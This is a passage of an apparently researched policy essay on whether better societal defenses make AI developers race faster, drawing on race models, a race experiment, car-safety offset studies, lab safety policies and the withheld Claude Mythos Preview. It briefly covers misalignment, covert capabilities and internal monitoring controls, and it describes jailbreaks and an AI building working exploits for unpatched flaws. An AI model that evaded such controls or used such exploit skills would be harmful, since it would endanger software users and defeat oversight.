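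A race doesn't rule out risk compensation, because better defenses weaken the fear of shared ruin that slows firms down but not the fear of a rival that speeds them up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a slightly earlier paper in which a firm that stops can never restart, has the same mechanism. If the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. When firms can see each other stop, they go no further than the point where the proportional gain in profit from continuing equals the hazard. A lower hazard moves that point further out.

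Other defenses have the opposite effect. If safety progress in the example speeds up from g = 0.5 to g = 0.8, the cutoffs drop to 0.2 and 0.4, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can sustain pacing again. They would also develop at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5 without taking any risk. In that case, it would be good for developers to speed up because society is better prepared.

### Where the models disagree

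Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, so a small change in hazard can tip them from permanent restraint into permanent racing. Labs in Gan's model respond more gradually because each commits to one research share. They also have no safe speed, since every level of capability carries some danger until the takeoff period ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger lasts for as long as capability stays ahead of safety. Gan's labs compete for a single prize at the end, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits throughout.

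The findings on secrecy also differ. Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close just tempts them to cut more. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate if they see a rival pulling ahead, which helps sustain pacing.

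Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's agree on the main point, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they share assumptions that favor that conclusion. Both assume that companies judge the hazard correctly and lose everything in a catastrophe.

### Races with little caution left

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model of the race to artificial general intelligence, in which players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the shared catastrophe. Better defenses would therefore not change their speed. Gan's labs end up in a similar position when competition is fiercer. The research share is 11 percent with two labs and 50 percent with three. It reaches the 95 percent maximum with four labs, or with three if the contest is twice as decisive.

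Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a race model with Robert Trager, likewise concludes that safety breakthroughs are most useful when companies already run at the limit of performance. The group says a breakthrough can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, including that it helps equally at all levels of performance, and considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice. The 160 percent offset above also assumes an equal cut in hazard at every level, so the same caution applies to it.

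Controls on compute affect developers' pace more directly, by raising the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled labs that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. When the price rises for every lab, identical labs buy less compute for both purposes. This reduces the risk of disaster only if a lab that doubled both kinds of spending would end up with a more dangerous system. If doubling both would make its system safer, the higher price increases the risk even though it slows the race.

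## Experiments and field studies of how people respond to risk

The race models assume that developers adjust their speed when the danger changes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race by pairing strangers online and having them race for money at three levels of risk.

### The race experiment

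Each player represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Unsafe also earned more points per round than Safe, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

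Players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback at the end that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on their group. A winner in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Players who lost the race faced no setback and kept their points from each round.

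Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference. The table shows how often the 338 players in their main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round on, and the average points a player would earn by making the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
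|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

The payoffs may explain this. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe earns more whatever the opponent does. At both 60 and 90 percent, a player who picks one course for the whole race earns more by matching the opponent, playing Safe against Safe and Unsafe against Unsafe. The best response is therefore the same at both levels, even though the maximum risk is one and a half times as high at 90 percent.

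In simple tests, the 10 percent group's difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing their first results, and recruited it separately. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The simple tests also treat the two players in a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that accounts for nationality and pairing.

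Even if the gap is real, the extra risk-taking offsets only about 3 percent of the benefit of lowering the maximum risk. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate would face a 33.5 percent risk of a setback. Lowering the maximum to 10 percent would cut that risk to 5.6 percent if behavior stayed the same, but the higher rate of Unsafe play makes it 6.4 percent. However, the game left little room for a larger offset. If everyone had switched to Unsafe in every round, the offset would still have been only about 16 percent.

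### What moved the players

An opponent's last move predicted behavior better than the level of risk did. In the fullest models, the coefficient on an opponent's Unsafe move is about 0.6, enough to raise an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 percent. Some of this effect may come from pairs in which both people were reckless throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a different model with a separate baseline for each pair, the coefficient was 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

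The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one model and not significant in another. By contrast, after a round in which only one player had chosen Unsafe, that player was estimated to be more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. People who had picked riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to play Unsafe.

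Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of opponents and race position only after their registered predictions had failed, and they caution that these associations may not be causal. The players were 28 years old on average and could earn a bonus of at most £5, so their behavior is weak evidence about executives with billions of dollars and a reputation at stake. The risk was also private, so a rival's setback did not hurt other players, whereas in the race models a catastrophe at one lab ruins everyone.

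The biggest gap for the question of outside defenses is that each player faced the same maximum risk throughout, so nobody learned partway through that the world had become safer.

A follow-up experiment could test this directly. Pairs would first race with a maximum risk of 60 percent. Before a second race, the experimenter would tell a random half of the pairs that an outside organization had paid for defenses and that the maximum was now 30 percent. The other half would race again at 60 percent. If the first group increased its Unsafe play by more than the second group, the difference would be risk compensation. Participants would need several speeds to choose from, and the starting risk would have to be high enough that most of them held back. Otherwise, they would again have little room to become less cautious.

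The experiment should also vary who gets hurt. In one version, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings, much as a loss of control over AI might hurt every developer. In another, it would take money from a third participant who had no say in the race, which is closer to an attack on a hospital. Having some players race alone would isolate the effect of a rival. The version with a third participant matters most for AI policy, because its defenses protect someone other than the person choosing the speed.

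Fernández Domingos and Han say there is limited direct evidence on races of this kind. They cite a repeated patent-race experiment (Zizzo, 2002) and work on simulation games about AI races (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025). They also review the wider experimental literature on contests, in which people often take more risk when it improves their standing, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner takes most of the prize.

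### Car safety since 1975

Studies of drivers have the advantage that the danger is real. Peltzman's 1975 study examined safety equipment that the US government made compulsory in cars in the mid to late 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, this included seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman used past trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that the actual rate was no lower, so the expected reduction in deaths had been almost entirely offset. His data suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

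Critics soon challenged this. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in its own time series, but much less than the safety devices' direct benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he maintains that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

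Seat-belt laws later made a better test possible, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists across states from 1983 to 1997. Careless drivers can kill these people, and a car's seat belts don't protect them. Belt use had no significant effect on their deaths. Some earlier studies had found that higher belt use went with more deaths, but people may buckle up because the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

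*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Deaths among people outside the car didn't rise in the main models, but they did in a few alternative versions, mostly ones that gave populous states more weight and looked at states that replaced a weaker law with a primary one.

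A study of individual drivers suggests the opposite. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 people in Washington State, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues infer that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips. A null result is weak evidence for this. Engineers had expected early airbags to reduce injuries by 20 percent, but the whole sample had only 16 accidents with a visible injury or worse, too few to detect such a change. The finding on antilock brakes and collisions is more informative because it draws on more than 600 accidents.

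Two of the same researchers, Maheshri and Winston, have since reviewed the field in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026). They report that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent in estimates based on crash tests and police accident reports, but by around 10 percent in studies of whole states. They attribute the difference largely to methods that ignore how drivers behave, including whether they choose to wear a belt. They also argue that controlled tests can't reveal offsetting when nobody in them faces real danger. That objection would apply to a £5 race game too.

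Maheshri and Winston say that differences in the studies' settings cannot explain the contrast, but much of it may come from what the studies measure. A belt law gets only some people to start wearing belts. By Cohen and Einav's estimate, a primary law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and average use without a law was 30 percent. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, such a law should reduce occupant deaths by about 11 percent. Anderson and colleagues found a reduction of 5 to 9 percent, which falls short of the expected benefit by between a fifth and just over half. The shortfall could come partly from riskier driving. It could also arise because cautious people, who were unlikely to crash anyway, were the first to obey the law.

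For ordinary driving, then, a full offset looks very unlikely and a small one is hard to rule out.

### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing offers cleaner data. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the main American series, because they could observe "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions", as Sobel told Insurance Journal in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). According to a motorsport blog post, *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they found that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving in races from 1972 to 1993. A separate check on five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty, also showed more accidents as cars became safer.

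If 2 percent more recklessness means 2 percent more crashes, and each crash is 10 percent less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by about 8 percent. The extra crashes then offset about 18 percent of the safety gain. Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8 percent for each 10 percent gain in safety, according to *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014), an economics blog post. By the same arithmetic, that would offset up to a third of the gain.

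In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) used a rule change as a natural experiment: the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash. Accidents on the track increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the device does not protect.

The largest racing offset comes from Formula One. The abstract of *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that safety changes in the series between 1963 and 1973 had, on average, no effect on driver casualties, which is a full offset. The result may differ from NASCAR's because fear of death was holding Formula One drivers back more in those years, but this is only a guess, since the two sports also differ in their cars, tracks and rules.

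### When offsets are large

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell suggests that the difference between racing, ordinary driving and flying depends on how much people would gain by being reckless. Going slightly faster makes a racing driver noticeably more likely to win, but would save an airline pilot's passengers only a few minutes. AI developers are much more like the racing driver, because an earlier release can bring in customers and investment before a rival does.

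A large reward for speed does not guarantee a large offset. In the race experiment, the prize was worth far more than the points from any single round, and players chose Unsafe more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. People who want to win that badly already take many risks, so they have less room to take more when the danger falls. A developer already close to full speed likewise has less room to speed up.

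A second condition is that people can see how much safer they have become, and AI developers meet it only partly. A driver feels the restraint on his neck and sees colleagues walk away from crashes. A developer can read about a patching campaign or a new vaccine stockpile but will struggle to tell how much safer either has made anyone. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to provide some feedback, but engineered pandemics are not, so a developer would have to rely on expert judgment about whether biological defenses work. Trammell notes that even car drivers may take a long time to learn that their cars have become safer, which is another reason to expect a delayed response. Seeing the risk isn't enough either, because players in the race experiment saw their accumulated risk on screen in every round and still behaved alike at 60 and 90 percent.

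Racing differs most from AI development in who suffers the harm. In the NASCAR and Formula One studies, the safety improvements protected the drivers who chose the speed, whereas an AI company gains only indirectly when hospitals patch their software. We should therefore expect better protection against ordinary cyberattacks to speed developers up less than the racing results suggest, unless fear of harming others is already a major reason for their delays. A closer equivalent of the HANS device would be a law shielding developers from liability, and the rise in danger to pit crews is a reason to worry that such a law would endanger other people. Defenses against a catastrophe that would kill the developer's own staff also resemble the racing improvements more than defenses against misuse do.

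## What developers' written safety policies say about outside defenses

Some AI companies have published the conditions under which they would slow down, so if their pace depends on how well defended society is, their safety policies are an obvious place to look for that condition. Anthropic's conditions for delay mention competitors repeatedly but never mention patched software, vaccines or any other protection for potential victims. OpenAI has also reserved the right to loosen its requirements in response to a competitor's actions. Outside defenses can still affect these decisions by lowering a company's estimate of the risk.

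Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks of their own, which may differ on this point.

### When Anthropic has to wait

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its strongest commitments to delay, in an appendix about competitors, apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration looks likely.

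| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | When the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed | Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay development and deployment as needed | Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
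| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay | |
| A competitor is close behind and its protections are weak | No commitment to delay | |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the others. The race models also describe this situation, in which a careful developer fears that a less careful one will overtake it.

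Anthropic now commits to delay if it holds a significant lead, or if it has no lead but all its close competitors are demonstrably careful. The second condition resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that it is ahead before the first condition applies, but it can end the delay as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant.

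These terms date from February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the original September 2023 version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers failed to adopt similar ones, and the rewrite made this dependence on competitors part of the rule itself.

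Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise before this had happened, saying that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

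In April 2026, after readers had found the new text unclear, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. The current version goes a little further and says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases that the appendix leaves out. This wording describes an attitude, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

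Better-protected hospitals or larger vaccine stockpiles would not change which row of the table applies to Anthropic. Export controls on chips could, because they affect how close competitors are. If the controls kept every competitor far behind, Anthropic would be more likely to have the lead that obliges it to wait, so this defense would slow the company down. The effect is probably small in practice, since export controls do little to hold back OpenAI or Google.

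A general shortage of chips might have the opposite effect. In July, Anthropic clarified that the research threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Scarce computing power could be one of those factors, in which case the commitments to delay would not apply unless a model could already replace the whole research staff.

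### How defenses can lower the risk estimate

Before ending a delay it made for safety reasons, Anthropic needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "along the lines of" its recommendations to the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons that already exist, the recommended standard is that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using a model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require developer safeguards, such as restrictions on what the model will do, quick detection of misuse and precautions against theft. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must also analyze the risk that remains "after accounting for our mitigations".

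But the standard concerns the likelihood of harm, and a developer's safeguards are only one of the obstacles to an attacker causing a catastrophe. The threshold for new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 makes this clearer. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide its work. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for such a specialist through design, testing, formulation and dissemination.

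Anthropic calls this scarce expertise "currently the primary barrier". If a model supplies that expertise, the remaining barriers matter more, including outside defenses such as DNA order screening. Whether a new pathogen could do as much damage as COVID-19 depends partly on how quickly health authorities detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine.

The following calculation uses these stages with invented numbers. It assumes one serious attempt a year by a team that needs the model's help.

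| Stage | Before | After better defenses |
|---|---|---|
| The team gets past the developer's safeguards | 10% | 10% |
| It then produces and spreads the agent | 10% | 5% |
| The outbreak becomes catastrophic | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe in a year | 0.5% | 0.125% |

The bottom row is the product of the stages. Suppose the developer refuses to release any model that carries more than a 0.2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. The same model, unchanged, fails this test before the defenses improve and passes afterwards. A fixed limit and an honest calculation are enough to bring the release forward, even if nobody at the company decides that a safer world justifies more risk. The developer could instead respond to the improvement by relaxing its own safeguards. If it let the chance of getting past them rise from 10 to 40 percent, the risk would return to 0.5 percent and the offset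 would be 100 percent.

Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" could refer to either a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Suppose a team has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without the model and a 4 percent chance with it. Defenses that stop half of all attacks would reduce these figures to 0.5 and 2 percent. The model would still make the team four times as likely to succeed, but it would add 1.5 percentage points of risk instead of 3. The defenses would therefore give the developer a new reason to release the model, and so could speed up its release, only if the developer goes by the difference, which seems the better measure of harm to the public.

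Anthropic has relaxed a requirement by this kind of reasoning before, though not because of an outside defense. In May 2025, it decided that its security standard for models that could help with such weapons did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought they would more likely get one through a jailbreak (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. A developer could similarly relax a requirement if it were convinced that strong outside barriers made an attack unlikely to succeed.

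The closest thing to a written rule about outside protection concerns regulation. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies or states inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Good outside governance would therefore reduce the security Anthropic needs, and might let it finish preparing sooner. This would be a fairly harmless form of risk compensation, because the regime that justified the lower security would also restrain the most likely thieves.

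According to the policy, Anthropic wants to encourage other outside defenses. It promises to identify the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. It does not commit to waiting until policymakers act on the recommendations.

For loss of control over AI, outside defenses can affect the risk estimate in fewer ways. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of claims to make its case about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic judges that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

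The chance of catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model is misaligned and able to act on it, multiplied by the chance that nothing stops it. Outside defenses can reduce only the second factor. The controls Anthropic describes in an appendix are its own: monitoring of internal use, isolated computing environments, review of code changes and security for the model weights.

### Competitors as a reason to require less

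OpenAI's main safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. In a separate document published in May about how it complies with new laws, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject recommendations about deploying a model, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

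When OpenAI announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew immediate criticism.

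This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. If criminals can already get certain help from a competitor's unguarded model, blocking that help at OpenAI may protect few people. But one careless release can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose five developers each consider only how much risk their own model adds to that of the other four. Each may correctly conclude that it adds very little, and all five may release models that none would have released alone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits this effect, but if developers compare themselves only with the least careful company, that company's safeguards still determine how far the others can loosen theirs.

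Outside defenses could make it easier for OpenAI to conclude that an adjustment meets its condition on overall harm, because a given reduction in safeguards does less damage when potential victims are well protected. But as the company described the provision, OpenAI could not make an adjustment until after the competitor's release, and better patching would affect only how large the adjustment could be.

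OpenAI's framework also shows that a judgment about a model can include an unstated judgment about society. In explaining why it needed the update, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, because even without safeguards they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But how capable a model has to be to pose a severe risk depends on the defenses it faces. Hacking ability that is harmless against well-maintained software may be disastrous against a neglected hospital network.

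Anthropic attaches procedural requirements to its own marginal-risk test. If it finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and relies partly on other companies' models to justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its capabilities and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report, along with the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy.

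These steps make the argument more visible and slower to use, but Anthropic sets no level of absolute risk above which the argument can't be used. It does promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. Readers of its reports should therefore be able to tell whether Anthropic considers a model safe or considers it dangerous but a small addition to the total risk, though it could release the model on the same date in either case.

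### The White House accord

Google, Meta and xAI have also signed a shared statement of what developers should do. On September 29, 2026, their chief executives joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with the heads of Anthropic and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

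- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
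- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says laws might eventually follow. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

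None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. If an auditor found a serious fault, fixing it might cause a delay, but the length of that delay would depend on the company's own controls. None of the layers tests whether software maintainers, hospitals or health authorities are ready for the next model. Under the accord, signatories therefore have no reason to wait for society's defenses, or permission to speed up when those defenses improve.

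The accord also doesn't seem to be the "credible industry-wide safety regime" that would let Anthropic lower its security, because it doesn't penalize companies that ignore it. Amodei told reporters at the signing that it was only "a start". In his second essay on pacing, he credited the accord with promoting steps similar to his own proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies, but he looked to legislation for limits on speed.

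### Whether a policy that can change is evidence

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so the policy cannot bind the company once it has decided to break a commitment. The February 2026 rewrite removed the commitment that would have been hardest to keep.

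Many of the revisions were minor, though, and some tightened the rules. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The company also records each change publicly, so outsiders can compare revision dates with release dates and see whether Anthropic dropped a requirement just before releasing a model that would have failed it.

A developer's reasons for revising a safety rule are informative even if the rule is weak. When Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause, it had to explain the change publicly, and it pointed to competitors rather than arguing that society had become better able to cope with dangerous models. This is only modest evidence that competition weighed more heavily than outside defenses, because a company that did rely on better defenses would have little reason to say so.

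Anthropic's policy doesn't promise to hold dangerous models back until defenders are ready. This omission is more telling, because the company would have had good reason to publicize such a promise. Anthropic may have left it out because society's defenses played little part in its plans, or because it didn't want other people to control its release dates, since hospitals and software maintainers could take years to prepare. The text doesn't show which explanation is right.

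By late 2026 the policy was affecting at least some of what Anthropic did. In November, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said the company had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock market listing. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause may not have come from the policy's commitments to delay, because Anthropic had kept the freedom to pause for other reasons.

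Anthropic had already used that freedom in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Written rules are therefore an incomplete guide to whether a developer responds to outside defenses. The rules openly let Anthropic and OpenAI require less of themselves because of a competitor's conduct, but they leave decisions about defenders mostly to the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

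## Claude Mythos Preview: a release held back for defenders, then made

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, though no rule required it to. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. Nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class to the public, although most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found almost certainly remained unfixed.

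If outside defenses ever affect a developer's pace, they should do so here, because the danger came from poorly protected software and Anthropic was paying to help fix it.

### The decision in April

The public learned of the model by accident. On March 26, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left a draft announcement publicly accessible. In the draft, Anthropic planned to give organizations early access as "a head start" against an expected wave of AI-driven attacks, and described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted a plan to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Cost was therefore already a reason for a slow launch before Anthropic announced the model.

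On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

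An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take it over. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to build exploits for known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser without some of its usual protections. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later listed the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited rollout.

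More than 99 percent of the flaws found by then had no patch. Anthropic was paying professionals to check the most serious ones before reporting them, to avoid overwhelming software maintainers with false alarms, and the checking took time. A general release that day, without new safeguards, would have helped attackers find thousands of unpatched flaws.

The argument for acting quickly was mostly about other developers. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders "to begin securing the most important systems" before models with similar abilities became widely available. That would give them a defenders' head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers can't yet get. It ends, even if the defenders haven't finished, when somebody releases a comparable model without safeguards.

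In April, Anthropic said only that it would not be long before other companies had models like Mythos Preview. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

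### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

By May 22, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what had happened to those 6,202.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number by May 22 |
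|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked ones, at maintainers' request) | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 75 patches cover 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, but most flaws had not yet reached a maintainer. Based on the share that checkers had confirmed, Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. Maintainers had patched about 2 percent of those. The patches had taken at least the six weeks since April 7, and at that rate the rest would take more than six years.

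Anthropic expected the rate to rise because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. The company also suspected that it had missed some patches released without an announcement. But it acknowledged a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

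Companies fixing their own code went faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a new Anthropic tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model already on general sale.

On June 2, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thought "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

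### The condition for a general release

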